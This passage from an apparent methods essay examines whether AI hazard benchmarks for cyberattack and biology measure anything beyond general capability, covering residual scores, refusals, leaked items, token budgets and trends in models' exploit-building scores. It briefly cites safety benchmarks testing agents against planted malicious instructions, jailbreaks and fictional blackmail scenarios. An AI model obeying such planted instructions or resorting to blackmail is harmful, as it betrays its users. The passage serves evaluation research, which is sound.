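With several scores for each ability, a latent-variable model can estimate the errors instead of assuming them. It treats general capability and cyber skill as unobserved variables, each of which influences several test scores. Westfall and Yarkoni compared this approach with ordinary regression, using data from 604 people who had taken two personality questionnaires. Three of the traits measured were supposed to be the same in both questionnaires. Ordinary regression found many behaviors that each questionnaire's measure of a trait seemed to predict independently of the other's, while the latent-variable model found almost none.

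This protection requires a larger sample, especially when the control is unreliable. In their simulations of a control closely tied to both the predictor and the outcome, an 80% chance of detecting a true partial correlation of 0.3 required about 80 cases when the control was perfectly reliable, 180 when its reliability was 0.8, and 1,200 when it was 0.4. Most panels in studies of hazard tests have 20 to 60 models.

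Using several general measures takes fewer resources. An evaluator can split the general tests into two sets, adjust each hazard test with a different set, and then correlate the residuals, so the two adjustments no longer share an error. In the example with no hazard-specific signal, splitting the general measure reduces the false correlation from 0.47 to about 0.11, even though each half is less reliable than the whole. Doubling the measure's length by averaging in new general tests, while still using the whole measure for both adjustments, would reduce the false correlation only to 0.32.

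The same method works as a split-half check on a single hazard test. The evaluator splits the hazard tasks at random, adjusts the scores on each half using a different set of general tests, correlates the two sets of residuals, and applies the Spearman–Brown formula with *k* = 2. Averaging over many random splits makes the result less dependent on any one split. A correlation near zero means the test gives no reliable information about individual models beyond their general capability.

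### A real case: the audit of agent-safety tests

Wang and colleagues carried out one of the more thorough adjustments of this kind, and their results show that about 20 models are too few to support many firm conclusions. They audited four safety benchmarks for AI agents (AgentHarm, R-Judge, InjecAgent and AgentDojo) on up to 22 models from nine developers. InjecAgent and AgentDojo test whether an agent obeys malicious instructions planted in the material it reads. Only five models completed AgentDojo, too few to analyze.

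These benchmarks measure safety rather than dangerous skill, so the audit illustrates the method but is not direct evidence of whether cyber or biology tests measure anything specific to hazards.

To measure general capability, Wang and colleagues averaged each model's standardized scores on MMLU and GPQA. They then used partial rank correlation to compare three of the benchmarks with three outside tests: success at customer-service tasks, avoidance of blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios, and resistance to jailbreaks.

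| | Task success | Avoiding blackmail and leaks | Resisting jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| General measure, unadjusted | 0.60 | −0.44 | 0.08 |
| R-Judge (harmless records), adjusted | −0.09 | 0.37 | −0.11 |
| InjecAgent, adjusted | 0.16 | 0.28 | 0.21 |
| AgentHarm, adjusted | −0.23 | 0.13 | 0.72 |

The only adjusted correlation that clearly differs from zero is the 0.72 between AgentHarm and jailbreak resistance. Errors in the general measure can't explain it, because that measure was almost unrelated to jailbreak resistance, so there was little to adjust for. The more likely explanation is that both tests score whether a model goes along with harmful requests. Wang and colleagues therefore treat the result as convergent evidence, not as evidence of general safety.

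The estimate is also imprecise. Resampling whole developers gave a 95% interval from 0.17 to 0.97. Two models had no usable AgentHarm score, and when the researchers assumed both were very safe, the correlation fell to 0.46 and the interval included zero.

The other adjusted correlations are hard to interpret. The study could reliably detect only correlations of about 0.62 or more, so it would usually have missed a true correlation of 0.4. Small panels can also show correlations that disappear in larger ones. AgentHarm and R-Judge had a correlation of −0.64 in the smaller panel but +0.02 in the larger one. Even the larger panel's estimate ranged from −0.22 to +0.39, depending on which developer the researchers left out.

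Noisy tests don't seem to be the main reason for the disagreements. Split-half reliabilities, after the Spearman–Brown correction, were at least 0.96 for the three benchmarks and for MMLU and GPQA, but only 0.70 for the blackmail-and-leaks test. Wang and colleagues ran each model only once per test, so these figures measure consistency across tasks within a single run, not across repeated runs. The general capability measure also covers only knowledge and reasoning, so the residual scores could partly reflect skill at using tools.

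A hazard-test study of the same size would face a harder problem. Suppose two cyber tests measure exactly the same hazard-specific skill, and each has a residual reliability of 0.59. With an error-free general measure, their residuals would be expected to correlate at only 0.59, slightly below the smallest correlation that a study of 18 models can reliably detect. An evaluator could easily find no significant correlation between the residuals, even though both tests measure the same skill.

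## Finding out what a residual score measures

If a model's residual score stays about the same in a second run with new tasks, the score reflects something lasting about the model or about how evaluators test it, but not necessarily dangerous skill. An evaluator should check for five other causes: refusals, answer format and scoring, leaked test items, unequal token budgets or tools, and a developer's specialization in coding or agents.

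### Refusals scored as failures

Many hazard tests count a refusal as a wrong answer, so refusals can greatly lower the score of a model that could have answered correctly. In a 2026 assessment of a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, SecureBio reported that Anthropic's Opus 4 had refused more than 90% of a test on especially dangerous human pathogens and over half of a molecular biology test. GPT-5.4 had refused 35% of the pathogen test, while the pre-release GPT-5.5 refused 0.1%.

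How an evaluator scores refusals can reverse the order of two models. On World-Class Biology, GPT-5.4 refused about 16% of the questions and scored 57.2% on the rest, while the pre-release GPT-5.5 refused 4.9% and scored 53.2% on the rest. GPT-5.4 leads by four points if the evaluator ignores refusals, but if refusals count as wrong answers, it drops to about 48% while GPT-5.5 stays above 50%.

Leaving out refused questions only partly solves the problem, because the questions a model answers may be easier or harder than the ones it refuses. Suppose a model refuses 35% of a test and gets 70% of the remaining questions right. Its score without refusals could be anywhere from 45.5% to 80.5%. If it refuses 90% and still gets 70% of the rest right, the range is 7% to 97%, and we can learn almost nothing from the test about what the model knows.

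Refusals usually produce negative residuals, which become more negative as the questions look more dangerous. Removing dangerous material from the training data would produce the same pattern. The evaluator has to read the responses to tell the two apart, because a model that lacks the knowledge will tend to give wrong answers rather than refuse.

Some responses are hard to classify as refusals or attempts. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) describes "soft refusals" by OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which sometimes gave general advice on solving a hacking challenge without attempting it. SecureBio found that the pre-release GPT-5.5 stated a refusal in every run of a protein-design task, but still earned points because it then suggested alternatives that met some of the original criteria.

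Refusals can also make two hazard tests seem to agree. If the same models refuse questions on two biology tests, the residuals on the two tests will correlate even if all the models know the same amount of biology. Missing answers can cause a similar problem. *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset* reports that several models' missing answers were concentrated in particular subjects, so counting them as wrong could have made the subjects appear to measure separate abilities.

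The best remedy is to test a version of each model without refusal training or content filters. If such versions aren't available, the evaluator can compare models only on questions that all of them answered, and check whether the residuals follow the refusal rates. It also matters whether the same filters were active for every model. SecureBio tested the pre-release GPT-5.5 with OpenAI's biological content filter off, but GPT-5.4's refusal rate on one of SecureBio's tests included the effect of such filters.

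### Answer format and scoring

A model can do well on a multiple-choice hazard quiz partly because it is good at the format. *Every Wrong Answer Counts* (2026) analyzed 189 models' answers to 31,554 multiple-choice questions. Its statistical model predicted held-out answers better when it allowed for guessing, a preference for certain answer positions, and differences in how sharply models favor one option. If such habits are stable, they will recur in every run and make a residual score look reliable.

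The answer options can give away the answer. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of filtering dangerous material out of training data, removed the WMDP biology questions that three other models could answer correctly from the options alone, which left 868 questions. An evaluator can do the same, and can shuffle the options to see whether a model's score depends on their order.

Free-text answers have their own problems. Desai and colleagues told models to answer bAbI, a reasoning test, with a single word, but 52 of the 1,000 questions required a two-word answer. A model could get those questions right only by disobeying the instruction, and 47 models scored zero on them. In agentic tasks, small errors in using tools can hide what a model knows. SecureBio judged that pre-release GPT-5.5 had strong biological reasoning but sometimes made indentation errors when it submitted a Python script.

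A format effect should appear on every test with that format, whatever the subject. If a model beats its predicted score on a virology quiz, the evaluator can give it a geography quiz with the same number of options and the same scoring. A similar residual on both would suggest that the format is responsible. The evaluator can check this more directly by asking the same hazard questions in two formats and comparing the models' residuals.

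### Leaked test items

Kearns uses "contamination" to mean a model's exposure to benchmark data during training. Hazard tests are vulnerable to it because several of the best known are public. WMDP's questions are online, and Cybench's challenges come from past hacking competitions.

Contamination typically gives a model a large positive residual on a public test but not on a private test of the same skill. The private test may be harder, so the model's gap between the two scores has to be compared with the gap for other models. Suppose a panel of models averages 60% on a public cyber test and 50% on a private one, and one model scores 75% and 52%. Its 23-point gap is 13 points larger than the panel's, which would be hard to explain by the difference in difficulty alone.

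Meta's tests of Code World Model, a model for writing and reasoning about code, would allow this kind of comparison. The biology tests included public and private sets, and the cyber tests included 12 private templates for challenges in which a model must exploit a program. An evaluator can generate new versions of each template by changing the program's memory layout, so a model can't pass just by remembering one solution.

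If every model in the panel has seen the test, leaks may exaggerate progress without changing the residuals. Zhu gives the example of a price index based on benchmark scores, where removing the benchmarks flagged for contamination barely changed the ranking of models (rank correlation 0.998) but changed the index by 0.49 log points a year.

### Token budgets and tools

Agentic tests usually limit how many tokens a model may use, and the limit can affect the score as much as the model does. For AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, the institute and Irregular raised the limit on their private cyber tests and found that recent models could make productive use of 10 to 50 times the typical budget. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

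AISI found that each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points. It suggests that a model with a 5% success rate at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million, or about 5.4 points per doubling. At that rate, giving one model 8 million tokens and the others 2 million would add about 11 points to that model's score. The extra points would appear again in a second run with the same budgets.

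Running each model at several token budgets, to see whether its residual changes, is better than giving every model the same small budget. Newer models gained more from extra tokens than older ones, so a low limit would tend to give the newest models negative residuals, especially if their general capability scores came from tests with generous limits. AISI's runs at 50 million tokens cost only about $10 on average, and all cost less than $60, but reliable estimates require many tasks and repeats.

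Tools can matter even more. *The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions* (2026) compared results from several cyber benchmarks and found that, on each one, adding a harness (software that lets a model run commands and act on the results) made a bigger difference than moving from one model generation to the next. If an evaluator takes one model's score from its developer and another's from an outside tester, the difference in residuals could come mostly from the harnesses.

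The remedy is to change one setting at a time. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a joint exercise by government testers from Singapore, the UK and seven other members of an international network. In the cyber part, the testers used two sets of hacking challenges, Cybench and InterCode, and varied one setting while holding the others constant. An evaluator could vary the budget, the tools and the prompt in the same way, recomputing the residual each time.

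Testing models with the same setup makes comparisons fairer but may still put some models at a disadvantage. Meta gave all its models the same simple agent, with only Bash and Python as tools and 15 minutes per attempt, and acknowledged that richer tools might reveal more capability.

### A developer's specialization

Unlike the previous causes, specialization produces a residual that reflects real skill. A developer that trains its models heavily on long programming tasks may also improve their cyber scores, as the "Claudiness" in Epoch AI's data suggests. Quizzes can show a similar effect. *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning* found that models' rankings differed most clearly from their general ranking in quantitative subjects, such as college mathematics and physics. Models whose developers focused on math could therefore have positive residuals on a chemistry quiz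 with many calculations.

Zhu's two-test protocol for new benchmarks is a useful check. The evaluator first removes the release-date trend from every benchmark and tests whether the new benchmark forms a factor separate from the general factor. The evaluator then predicts the new benchmark's scores twice, once from a single general index and once from several factors. If several factors predict a hazard score much better than one index does, part of the residual comes from skills that ordinary tests already measure.

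Zhu applied the protocol to four benchmarks of paid professional work and tool use. The benchmarks did not form a separate factor under a rule Zhu had fixed in advance. A single index explained 77% of the variance in their scores, and three factors explained 81%. The three factors predicted scores better than the single index with linear methods but worse with methods based on decision trees, which fit the data less well.

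Zhu left the other three benchmarks in the data when predicting each one. An evaluator of hazard tests should instead remove every other hazard test. Otherwise, hazard-specific signal in those tests would improve the prediction, and the evaluator could mistake it for specialization.

### The multitrait-multimethod matrix

Each check so far tests for one cause. Campbell and Fiske's multitrait-multimethod matrix compares several at once. Here the traits are two hazards, biology and cyber, and the methods are two test formats, a quiz and an agentic task.

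Suppose that general capability accounts for 60% of the variance in every score, the hazard for 15%, the format for 10% and random error for 15%. The correlations would be:

| | Biology quiz | Cyber quiz | Biology agentic | Cyber agentic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology quiz | 0.85 | | | |
| Cyber quiz | 0.70 | 0.85 | | |
| Biology agentic | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.85 | |
| Cyber agentic | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.85 |

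The diagonal gives each test's reliability. *Occupational Safety within Non-Routine Manufacturing Processes* (2025), an ergonomics study, lists Campbell and Fiske's rules for reading such a table. Applied to this one, they require that:

- The reliabilities (0.85) are the highest numbers.
- The biology quiz correlates more strongly with the biology agentic task (0.75) than with the cyber agentic task (0.60), and likewise for the cyber quiz.
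- Tests of the same hazard in different formats (0.75) correlate more strongly than tests of different hazards in the same format (0.70).

The table meets all three conditions, but every correlation is high because general capability affects every score. The contrast is clearer in the residuals. The next table compares the example with one in which the hazard accounts for only 5% of the variance and the format for 20%. It assumes that general capability is measured without error.

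| Correlation between residuals | Hazard 15%, format 10% | Hazard 5%, format 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Same test, repeated | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Same hazard, different format | 0.38 | 0.13 |
| Different hazard, same format | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Different hazard, different format | 0 | 0 |

The hazard accounts for 60% of the stable variance in the residuals in the first case, but only 20% in the second. A stability check could not reveal this difference, because the residuals are equally reliable in both cases.

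The other causes also leave different patterns in the residuals:

| Cause | Residual correlations it raises |
|---|---|
| Hazard-specific skill | Same hazard, in either format |
| Refusals | Same hazard, in either format |
| Answer format or scoring | Same format, for either hazard |
| Leaked items | Usually none, because one test is affected |
| Token budgets, tools or agentic specialization | Agentic tasks, for either hazard |

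Refusals depend more on a question's subject than on its format, so the matrix can't distinguish them from dangerous skill. Evaluators should deal with refusals before computing the matrix. They can also add other methods. *Coordinates of Capability* (2026) suggests varying the language, for example by asking about Bengali idioms in both English and Bengali.

Meta's results give a small real example of one comparison in the matrix. Meta tested four open-weight models on the cybersecurity quiz in WMDP and on the 40 agentic tasks in Cybench. A model passed a Cybench task if it succeeded in at least one of ten attempts.

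| Model | WMDP cyber quiz | Cybench tasks passed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 70.5% | 7 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 69.0% | 10 |
| Code World Model | 63.6% | 10 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 61.4% | 11 |

Both tests are supposed to measure cyber skill, but their rank correlation is −0.95. However, this covers only four models, and the difference between 7 and 11 tasks could easily be chance. In another agentic test, on ten Hack The Box machines, Llama 4 Maverick completed an average of 54.2% of the intermediate steps and gpt-oss-120b completed 41.9%. The models in that test got detailed hints and the answer to any step they failed, so the two agentic tests may have required different skills.

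A much larger panel would still leave a lot of uncertainty. With 26 models, a rank correlation of 0.75 has a 95% interval from about 0.47 to 0.89, so a gap between 0.75 and 0.70 is weak evidence by itself. Adding more hazards and formats helps because it lets the evaluator compare averages over many pairs of tests.

### Desai and colleagues' 56 benchmarks

Desai and colleagues made such comparisons by testing 53 models on 17 capability benchmarks and 39 safety benchmarks. They sorted the benchmarks into 11 groups by what each was supposed to measure, such as reasoning, knowledge, bias or refusal. Existing benchmarks don't cover every concept in every format, so they couldn't fill in a complete matrix. They excluded four benchmarks on which the best models barely beat the median model, and four whose scores depended too heavily on output formatting.

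Among the remaining 48 benchmarks, model rankings agreed much better within capability groups than within safety groups, with an average rank correlation 0.29 higher. But the capability groups were hardly distinct from one another. With summarization left out, capability benchmarks correlated as strongly with benchmarks from other capability groups as with those from their own. Tests of refusing harmful requests were clearly distinct from tests of answering harmless ones, with an average correlation of −0.42 between them.

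The comparison of one shared ability with two separate ones, which used individual answers, gave a similar result. Using separate abilities improved AUC by an average of 0.011 for a reasoning test paired with a knowledge test, but by 0.032 for pairs within a safety group. By this measure, two safety tests with the same label had less in common than a reasoning test and a knowledge test. Desai and colleagues caution that the comparison assumes each benchmark measures a single ability, which may be false for many safety tests.

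To check whether a benchmark has the wrong label, they used this statistic:

relabeling statistic = average correlation with the proposed group − average correlation with its current group

They ignored the signs of the correlations and left the benchmark itself out of its current group. A positive difference favors the new label. Besides BBQ, they tested DecodingTrust-Fair, which asks a model to predict whether people earn more than $50,000 a year from details such as race, gender and education. It correlated more strongly with knowledge tests than with bias tests, by 0.14 (95% interval 0.05 to 0.24). A model that knows more about real inequality may predict larger gaps between groups and so get a worse fairness score. OR-Bench kept its label because its differences were between −0.62 and −0.52. An evaluator could use the same method to check whether a virology quiz belongs with other virology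 tests or with general science quizzes.

The best-known result comes from Desai and colleagues, who tested whether benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal correlated more strongly when they shared a concept or when they shared a format. The formats were multiple choice, free text scored by exact match, and free text scored by another language model. In a regression that included both shared format and shared concept, the coefficients were 0.275 for format and 0.138 for concept. When the researchers reduced format to two categories, tests scored by a language model and all others, the coefficients were 0.526 for format and −0.058 for concept.

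These figures are weaker evidence than they look, because format and concept overlapped heavily. Language models scored all but one of the refusal tests in this set and none of the other tests. An apparent effect of scoring by language model could therefore partly be a difference between refusal and capability. The remaining refusal test was multiple-choice and did cluster with other multiple-choice tests, but that is a single case. A comparison among the bias tests is more convincing. Scores for racial and gender bias on the same benchmark agreed better, by 0.72 on average, than scores for one kind of bias on different benchmarks.

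The researchers also split the models into 27 released before October 2024 and 26 released later. Eight of their nine main results held in both groups. The gap between agreement within capability groups and within safety groups grew from 0.21 to 0.38. The ninth result, that OR-Bench had the right label, pointed in the same direction in both groups but was no longer statistically clear. The later group ranges from Grok 4.1 Fast to tiny models such as Falcon3 1B, so the split is weak evidence of whether the results hold among the most capable models.

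The study's main limitation here is that it barely covers hazard tests. According to the appendix, WMDP is the only one of the 56 benchmarks that measures hazardous knowledge, and the researchers did not include it when they compared format with concept. They also left out multi-turn tasks, and so had no agentic hazard tests. Their results give good reason to suspect format effects in hazard tests, but do not show how large those effects are.

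Desai and colleagues also did not remove general capability before comparing benchmarks. They suggest that future work could do this by computing each benchmark's residual from the first principal component. No published study appears to have done so with their data. The adjustment would probably lower the coefficient for shared format, because some tests that share a format correlate mainly through general capability. Anyone who tries it should compute the component from the capability benchmarks alone. The data are public, and an evaluator could calculate separate residuals for WMDP's biology, chemistry and cyber questions. Comparing formats would require new tests.

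### Predicting the correlations in advance

A residual has so many possible causes that it is easy to explain after seeing it. Freiesleben recommends mapping out the web of expected relations, called a nomological network, before designing the benchmark. This also reduces the risk of construct underrepresentation, in which a test leaves out important parts of what it is meant to measure.

Freiesleben's example is reasoning. In the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human abilities, reasoning is one of several broad abilities. It sits above narrow tasks, such as continuing a sequence of numbers, and below a general factor that explains why the broad abilities correlate.

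A network for cyberattack skill might include finding vulnerabilities, writing exploits and moving from one compromised computer to others as its narrow tasks, with programming as a closely related skill and virology as a distantly related one. The evaluator could then predict that cyber residuals from a quiz and an agentic task will correlate, that they will rise after a developer trains a model on security material, and that they will have little relation to virology residuals. If the cyber and virology residuals correlated strongly, likely explanations would be that the same models refused questions on both tests or that the tests shared a format.

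Borsboom doubts that a network of relations can pin down what a psychological term means. Freiesleben replies that researchers can give language models far more tests than they can give people, and so build much richer networks. Still, a network borrowed from human psychology may not suit language models. Freiesleben accepts this risk, and Ilić and Gignac could not get a human-style structure to fit their data. Evaluators of hazard tests also have to predict how closely skills such as virology and exploit writing should be related, and the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory was not designed for that.

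## Evidence from cyberattack tests

The cybersecurity part of WMDP correlated at 0.86 with general capability, but it is a quiz, and the chat models in that panel are now old. Most cyber tests that influence decisions today require a model to break into something. Two organizations have published enough results on such tests to try some of the checks: Epoch AI, which combines many cyber benchmarks into one index, and AISI, which runs its own tests.

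### How the Cyber-ECI works

The general ECI includes almost no cyber benchmarks, so Epoch AI builds its Cyber-ECI in two steps:

1. It adds 34 cyber benchmarks to the general ones and fits the ECI's formula to all of them together. This gives each cyber benchmark a difficulty and a slope on the general scale.
2. As with its other field-specific indices, it then re-estimates each model's capability from that field's scores alone.

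The difference between a model's Cyber-ECI and its general ECI works as a residual score. The published general index includes so few cyber benchmarks that subtracting it does not cancel out the cyber results.

Because they share a scale, all of Epoch AI's field-specific indices rise at the same overall pace as the general one. If models' cyber skill had grown twice as fast as their general capability, the two indices would still climb together, because the joint fit matches the difficulty of each cyber benchmark to the general capability of the models that pass it. The Cyber-ECI therefore can't show whether cyber skill has outpaced general capability over several years, though it can show a sudden jump by one model or a model family's shift from underperforming to overperforming on cyber tests.

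Expressing a model's lead in months instead of index points helps, because stretching the scale changes the number of points but not the date when the trend line reaches the model's score.

The benchmarks that Epoch AI listed for its June 2026 analysis fall roughly into four groups:

| Kind of test | Benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Capture-the-flag exercises | AISI's suites at four difficulty levels, Cybench, InterCode-CTF, OpenAI's set |
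| Exploiting vulnerabilities in real software | ExploitBench, ExploitGym, CyberGym, CVE-Bench, SCONE-Bench, XBOW's web test |
| Multi-stage attacks on simulated networks | AISI's and OpenAI's cyber ranges, CyScenarioBench |
| Other | CTI-REALM (detecting attacks), NL2Bash (turning plain English into shell commands) |

CTI-REALM is the only one of these benchmarks that focuses on defense, and NL2Bash is close to an ordinary coding test. Most of the benchmarks count a single attempt, but SCONE-Bench gives credit if any of eight attempts succeeds. Epoch AI also had to judge how high a perfect model could score, and it set the maximum for ExploitGym at 65% because its developers estimated that only 60% to 70% of the vulnerabilities allow the required exploit. Any maximum of 50% or more gave similar results.

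### Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 against the cyber trend

In the June analysis, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the cyber trend. Epoch AI put OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released the same month, about three months ahead, with a 90% interval of 1 to 5 months. Much of Mythos Preview's lead came from ExploitGym, ExploitBench, SCONE-Bench and AISI's cyber ranges. It scored close to the maximum on Cybench and CyberGym, so those two benchmarks barely separated it from GPT-5.5.

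In AISI's capture-the-flag tests, by contrast, GPT-5.5 solved 71.4% of the expert-level tasks and Mythos Preview solved 68.6%, a difference within the margin of error, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. GPT-5.4 solved 52.4% and Claude Opus 4.7 solved 48.6%. AISI's earlier report, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, gave Mythos Preview 73%. The gap between Mythos Preview's two published scores (4.4 points) is larger than the gap between it and GPT-5.5 (2.8 points).

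Part of the disagreement arises because people meant different versions of Mythos Preview. Some evaluators tested an early version, which scores very close to GPT-5.5 on Epoch AI's index. Anthropic's partners received a stronger version in April. On "The Last Ones", AISI's 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network, the first version AISI tested finished 3 of 10 attempts, and a newer one finished 6. The newer version also finished a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had finished before. An evaluator who computes a residual needs cyber and general scores from the same version, or the difference between versions will look like hazard-specific signal.

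### Was the general jump as large?

Whether a general gain in capability explains Mythos Preview's cyber lead depends on how far ahead the model was on general tests, but Epoch AI's table of general capability scores doesn't include it. The writer Benjamin Todd notes in his newsletter that the model has no official score, and says outsiders believed it was on trend.

Anthropic's own version of the index, the AECI, uses hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks. To check for acceleration, Anthropic fitted one line to the scores of its best models before a chosen date and another to those after it, then divided the later slope by the earlier one. In the Mythos Preview system card, this ratio ranges from 1.86 to 4.3 depending on the date chosen. Anthropic warns that few of its benchmarks are hard enough to measure the model precisely, and that a different reasonable choice of benchmarks could raise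 or lower the score.

Anthropic later put Mythos Preview about 5.8 points above the trend for its earlier models, which was rising by 13.6 points a year. That amounts to a lead of about five months in general capability, which, unlike a slope ratio, can be compared directly with the cyber lead. The interval around the cyber lead is wide (3 to 13 months), so the two leads could easily be the same size.

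I don't think this settles the question, because the two leads use different trends. Anthropic's line covers only its own models, while GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview share a single cyber trend in Epoch AI's analysis. The better comparison is with the general trend across all developers, for which Epoch AI has published a table. It rises at about 14 points a year, or 1.2 points a month:

| Model | Release date (2026) | General ECI | Trend on that date | Months ahead of trend |
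|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 5 | 155.0 | 157.1 | −1.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | April 16 | 155.9 | 159.9 | −3.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 23 | 158.7 | 160.1 | −1.2 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 23 | 161.7 | 160.1 | +1.3 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 9 | 162.5 | 162.0 | +0.4 |

Anthropic's Opus models were two to three months behind this trend. Mythos Preview could therefore have been five months ahead of Anthropic's earlier models and only slightly ahead of the industry.

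Fable 5, the general-access release of Claude Mythos 5, provides a rough check on this. Its general score was almost exactly on trend, with a 90% interval from about two months behind to three months ahead. Epoch AI describes Mythos 5 as modestly better on cyber tests than its predecessor, Mythos Preview. Even if it were no better, it would have been about five months ahead of the cyber trend when it came out in June, two months after Mythos Preview. That suggests a larger jump in cyber ability than in general capability, although the intervals are wide enough for the difference to be small. Fable 5's safeguards may also have lowered its general score by blocking harmless benchmark questions.

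GPT-5.5 shows a smaller gap in the same direction. It is one month behind the general trend and three months ahead of the cyber trend. Some of this gap comes from how Epoch AI drew the general trend, which includes expensive "Pro" versions that evaluators may not have run on cyber tests. A line through the standard versions of GPT-5 and GPT-5.4 predicts a general ECI of 158.0 for GPT-5.5. It scored 158.7, about three weeks ahead of that line, so its lead is still larger on cyber tests than on general tests.

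None of these comparisons shows that the extra gain is specific to security. Cyber tests require a lot of programming and tool use, while the ECI also covers skills such as vision and advanced math. The next step would be to compare the Cyber-ECI with Epoch AI's software engineering index. If the lead disappeared, improved programming would be a better explanation than improved attack skill.

### The by-product view

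Anthropic attributes Mythos Preview's ability to write exploits to general gains in code, reasoning and autonomy. AISI raised the same explanation as a possibility after testing GPT-5.5. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports the institute as saying that further increases could follow quickly if cyberattack skill is emerging as a by-product of broader gains. The Decoder omitted this condition and presented the by-product view as AISI's conclusion.

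Some of the evidence that cyberattack tests mostly measure general capability is circumstantial. Two developers reached a similar level on AISI's expert tasks within weeks of each other, which would be a coincidence if each had made a separate breakthrough in security. But they could have bought similar security training data at about the same time. Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, the three models with both an expert-task score and a general ECI, also rank in that order on both measures, but two rankings of three models will match by chance one time in six.

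Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, provides a better test. Anthropic says it did not deliberately train this model on cybersecurity tasks and that any skill at them "likely comes from general improvements in capability rather than targeted training". If so, its cyber scores should be close to what its general capability predicts.

Anthropic ran four recent models on ExploitBench, which awards credit for up to 16 stages of progress on each of 41 vulnerabilities in a browser engine. The predicted scores in this table come from a straight line fitted to the logits of the actual scores:

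| Model | General ECI | ExploitBench score | Predicted score | Complete exploits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 155.9 | 31% | 29% | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 157.7 | 40% | 43% | 2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 161.6 | 70% | 71% | 99 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 162.5 (as Fable 5) | 78% | 77% | 132 |

Every model's score is within three points of its prediction. The number of complete exploits rose from 2 to 99 between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, but the score for partial progress rose about as much as expected from the gain in general capability. An evaluator who looked only at complete exploits could easily have mistaken the increase for a new, specific skill.

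However, four models from one developer are weak evidence, especially when two have similar low scores and two have similar high ones, because a line will almost always fit such data well. All four also came out between late May and late July, so if Anthropic had made that whole generation unusually good at writing exploits, perhaps through its coding data, the entire line would be higher and the residuals would be the same.

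Opus 5 and Mythos 5 have nearly equal general capability scores, at 162.1 and 161.3 on the AECI, a difference well within the error. Mythos 5 nevertheless completed a third more exploits, and Anthropic judges it the stronger model on cyber tasks overall. This could reflect a small hazard-specific difference, or a difference in general capability that the scores are too imprecise to show. Going by the slope of the fitted line, an extra 1.3 points of general ECI would account for the eight-point gap in ExploitBench scores, and each model's general score has a 90% interval about six points wide.

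CyScenarioBench, which Irregular developed, extends the comparison to other developers. Epoch AI collected the scores and confirmed with Irregular that they are comparable across companies. Meta's Muse Spark (general ECI 152.6) and Google's Gemini 3 Pro (153.1) both scored 0%, Opus 4.8 (157.7) scored 16.6%, and Mythos 5 scored 36.7%. The order is again consistent with general capability, although the two zeros are weak evidence. GPT-6 Astra later scored 59%, but Epoch AI's general table ends in August 2026 and does not include that model.

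The by-product view allows for nonzero residuals. Anthropic has concentrated its training on code and autonomy, so its models could score higher on cyber tests than predicted even without any security training. Mythos Preview's larger lead on cyber tests is therefore evidence against a single general ability that affects every score equally, but compatible with Anthropic's account.

Developers' statements about training are also inconclusive, because a developer can truthfully say that it didn't target security even if it used large amounts of programming data that include debugging and memory errors. More convincing evidence would come from training two copies of a model, one with security-related material and one without, and comparing their cyber and general scores.

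### Finding weaknesses and building exploits

If general capability drove all cyber skills equally, a model that was far ahead in one should be far ahead in the others. Building exploits was the only skill in which Epoch AI could show a clear lead for Mythos Preview, because strong models had no room left to improve on any benchmark of finding vulnerabilities.

Epoch AI used public records and found that, across 21 organizations, disclosures of high-severity and critical vulnerabilities exceeded the 2025 baseline by 142% in April 2026 and 262% in May. But Anthropic had also committed up to $100 million in usage credits to the search for vulnerabilities, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with that much spending. As with a comparison of two models given very different token budgets, the increase could reflect spending as well as capability.

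Other evidence suggests that older models were already good at the task. The startup AISLE reported that some small open models could recognize several of the vulnerabilities that Anthropic had used to showcase Mythos Preview. On curl, a heavily audited program that AI tools had already scanned, Mythos Preview found one low-severity vulnerability and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it found more than earlier tools had. However, curl may have had so few flaws left that even a far better model would have found little.

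Mythos Preview's profile therefore looks uneven, but this is only modest evidence of hazard-specific skill. Building an exploit requires a long chain of correct steps, so a gain in general capability can cause an abrupt jump in success. Reading code for errors may involve shorter chains and improve more gradually. Epoch AI also notes that skill at building exploits seems to help a model find flaws, since the model can check whether a suspected flaw is real before reporting it.

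Exploit tests also provide less independent evidence than the number of attempts suggests. In the Firefox test described in Anthropic's Mythos Preview system card, each model made 250 attempts from 50 starting points. Almost every successful run relied on the same two bugs. When Anthropic removed those bugs, Mythos Preview still did better than the older models, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored higher than it had before. Anthropic suspects that Sonnet 4.6 had focused on those two bugs because they looked promising, but couldn't exploit them. Resampling attempts to estimate uncertainty would make the scores look far more reliable than they are, so evaluators should resample vulnerabilities instead.

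### Cyber time horizons

The Cyber-ECI can't show whether cyber skill has grown faster than general capability over the long run, so that question needs a measure with its own scale. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* uses time horizons, which measure how long a cyber task can be, in expert working time, for a model to still succeed 80% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, had a horizon of 16 minutes.

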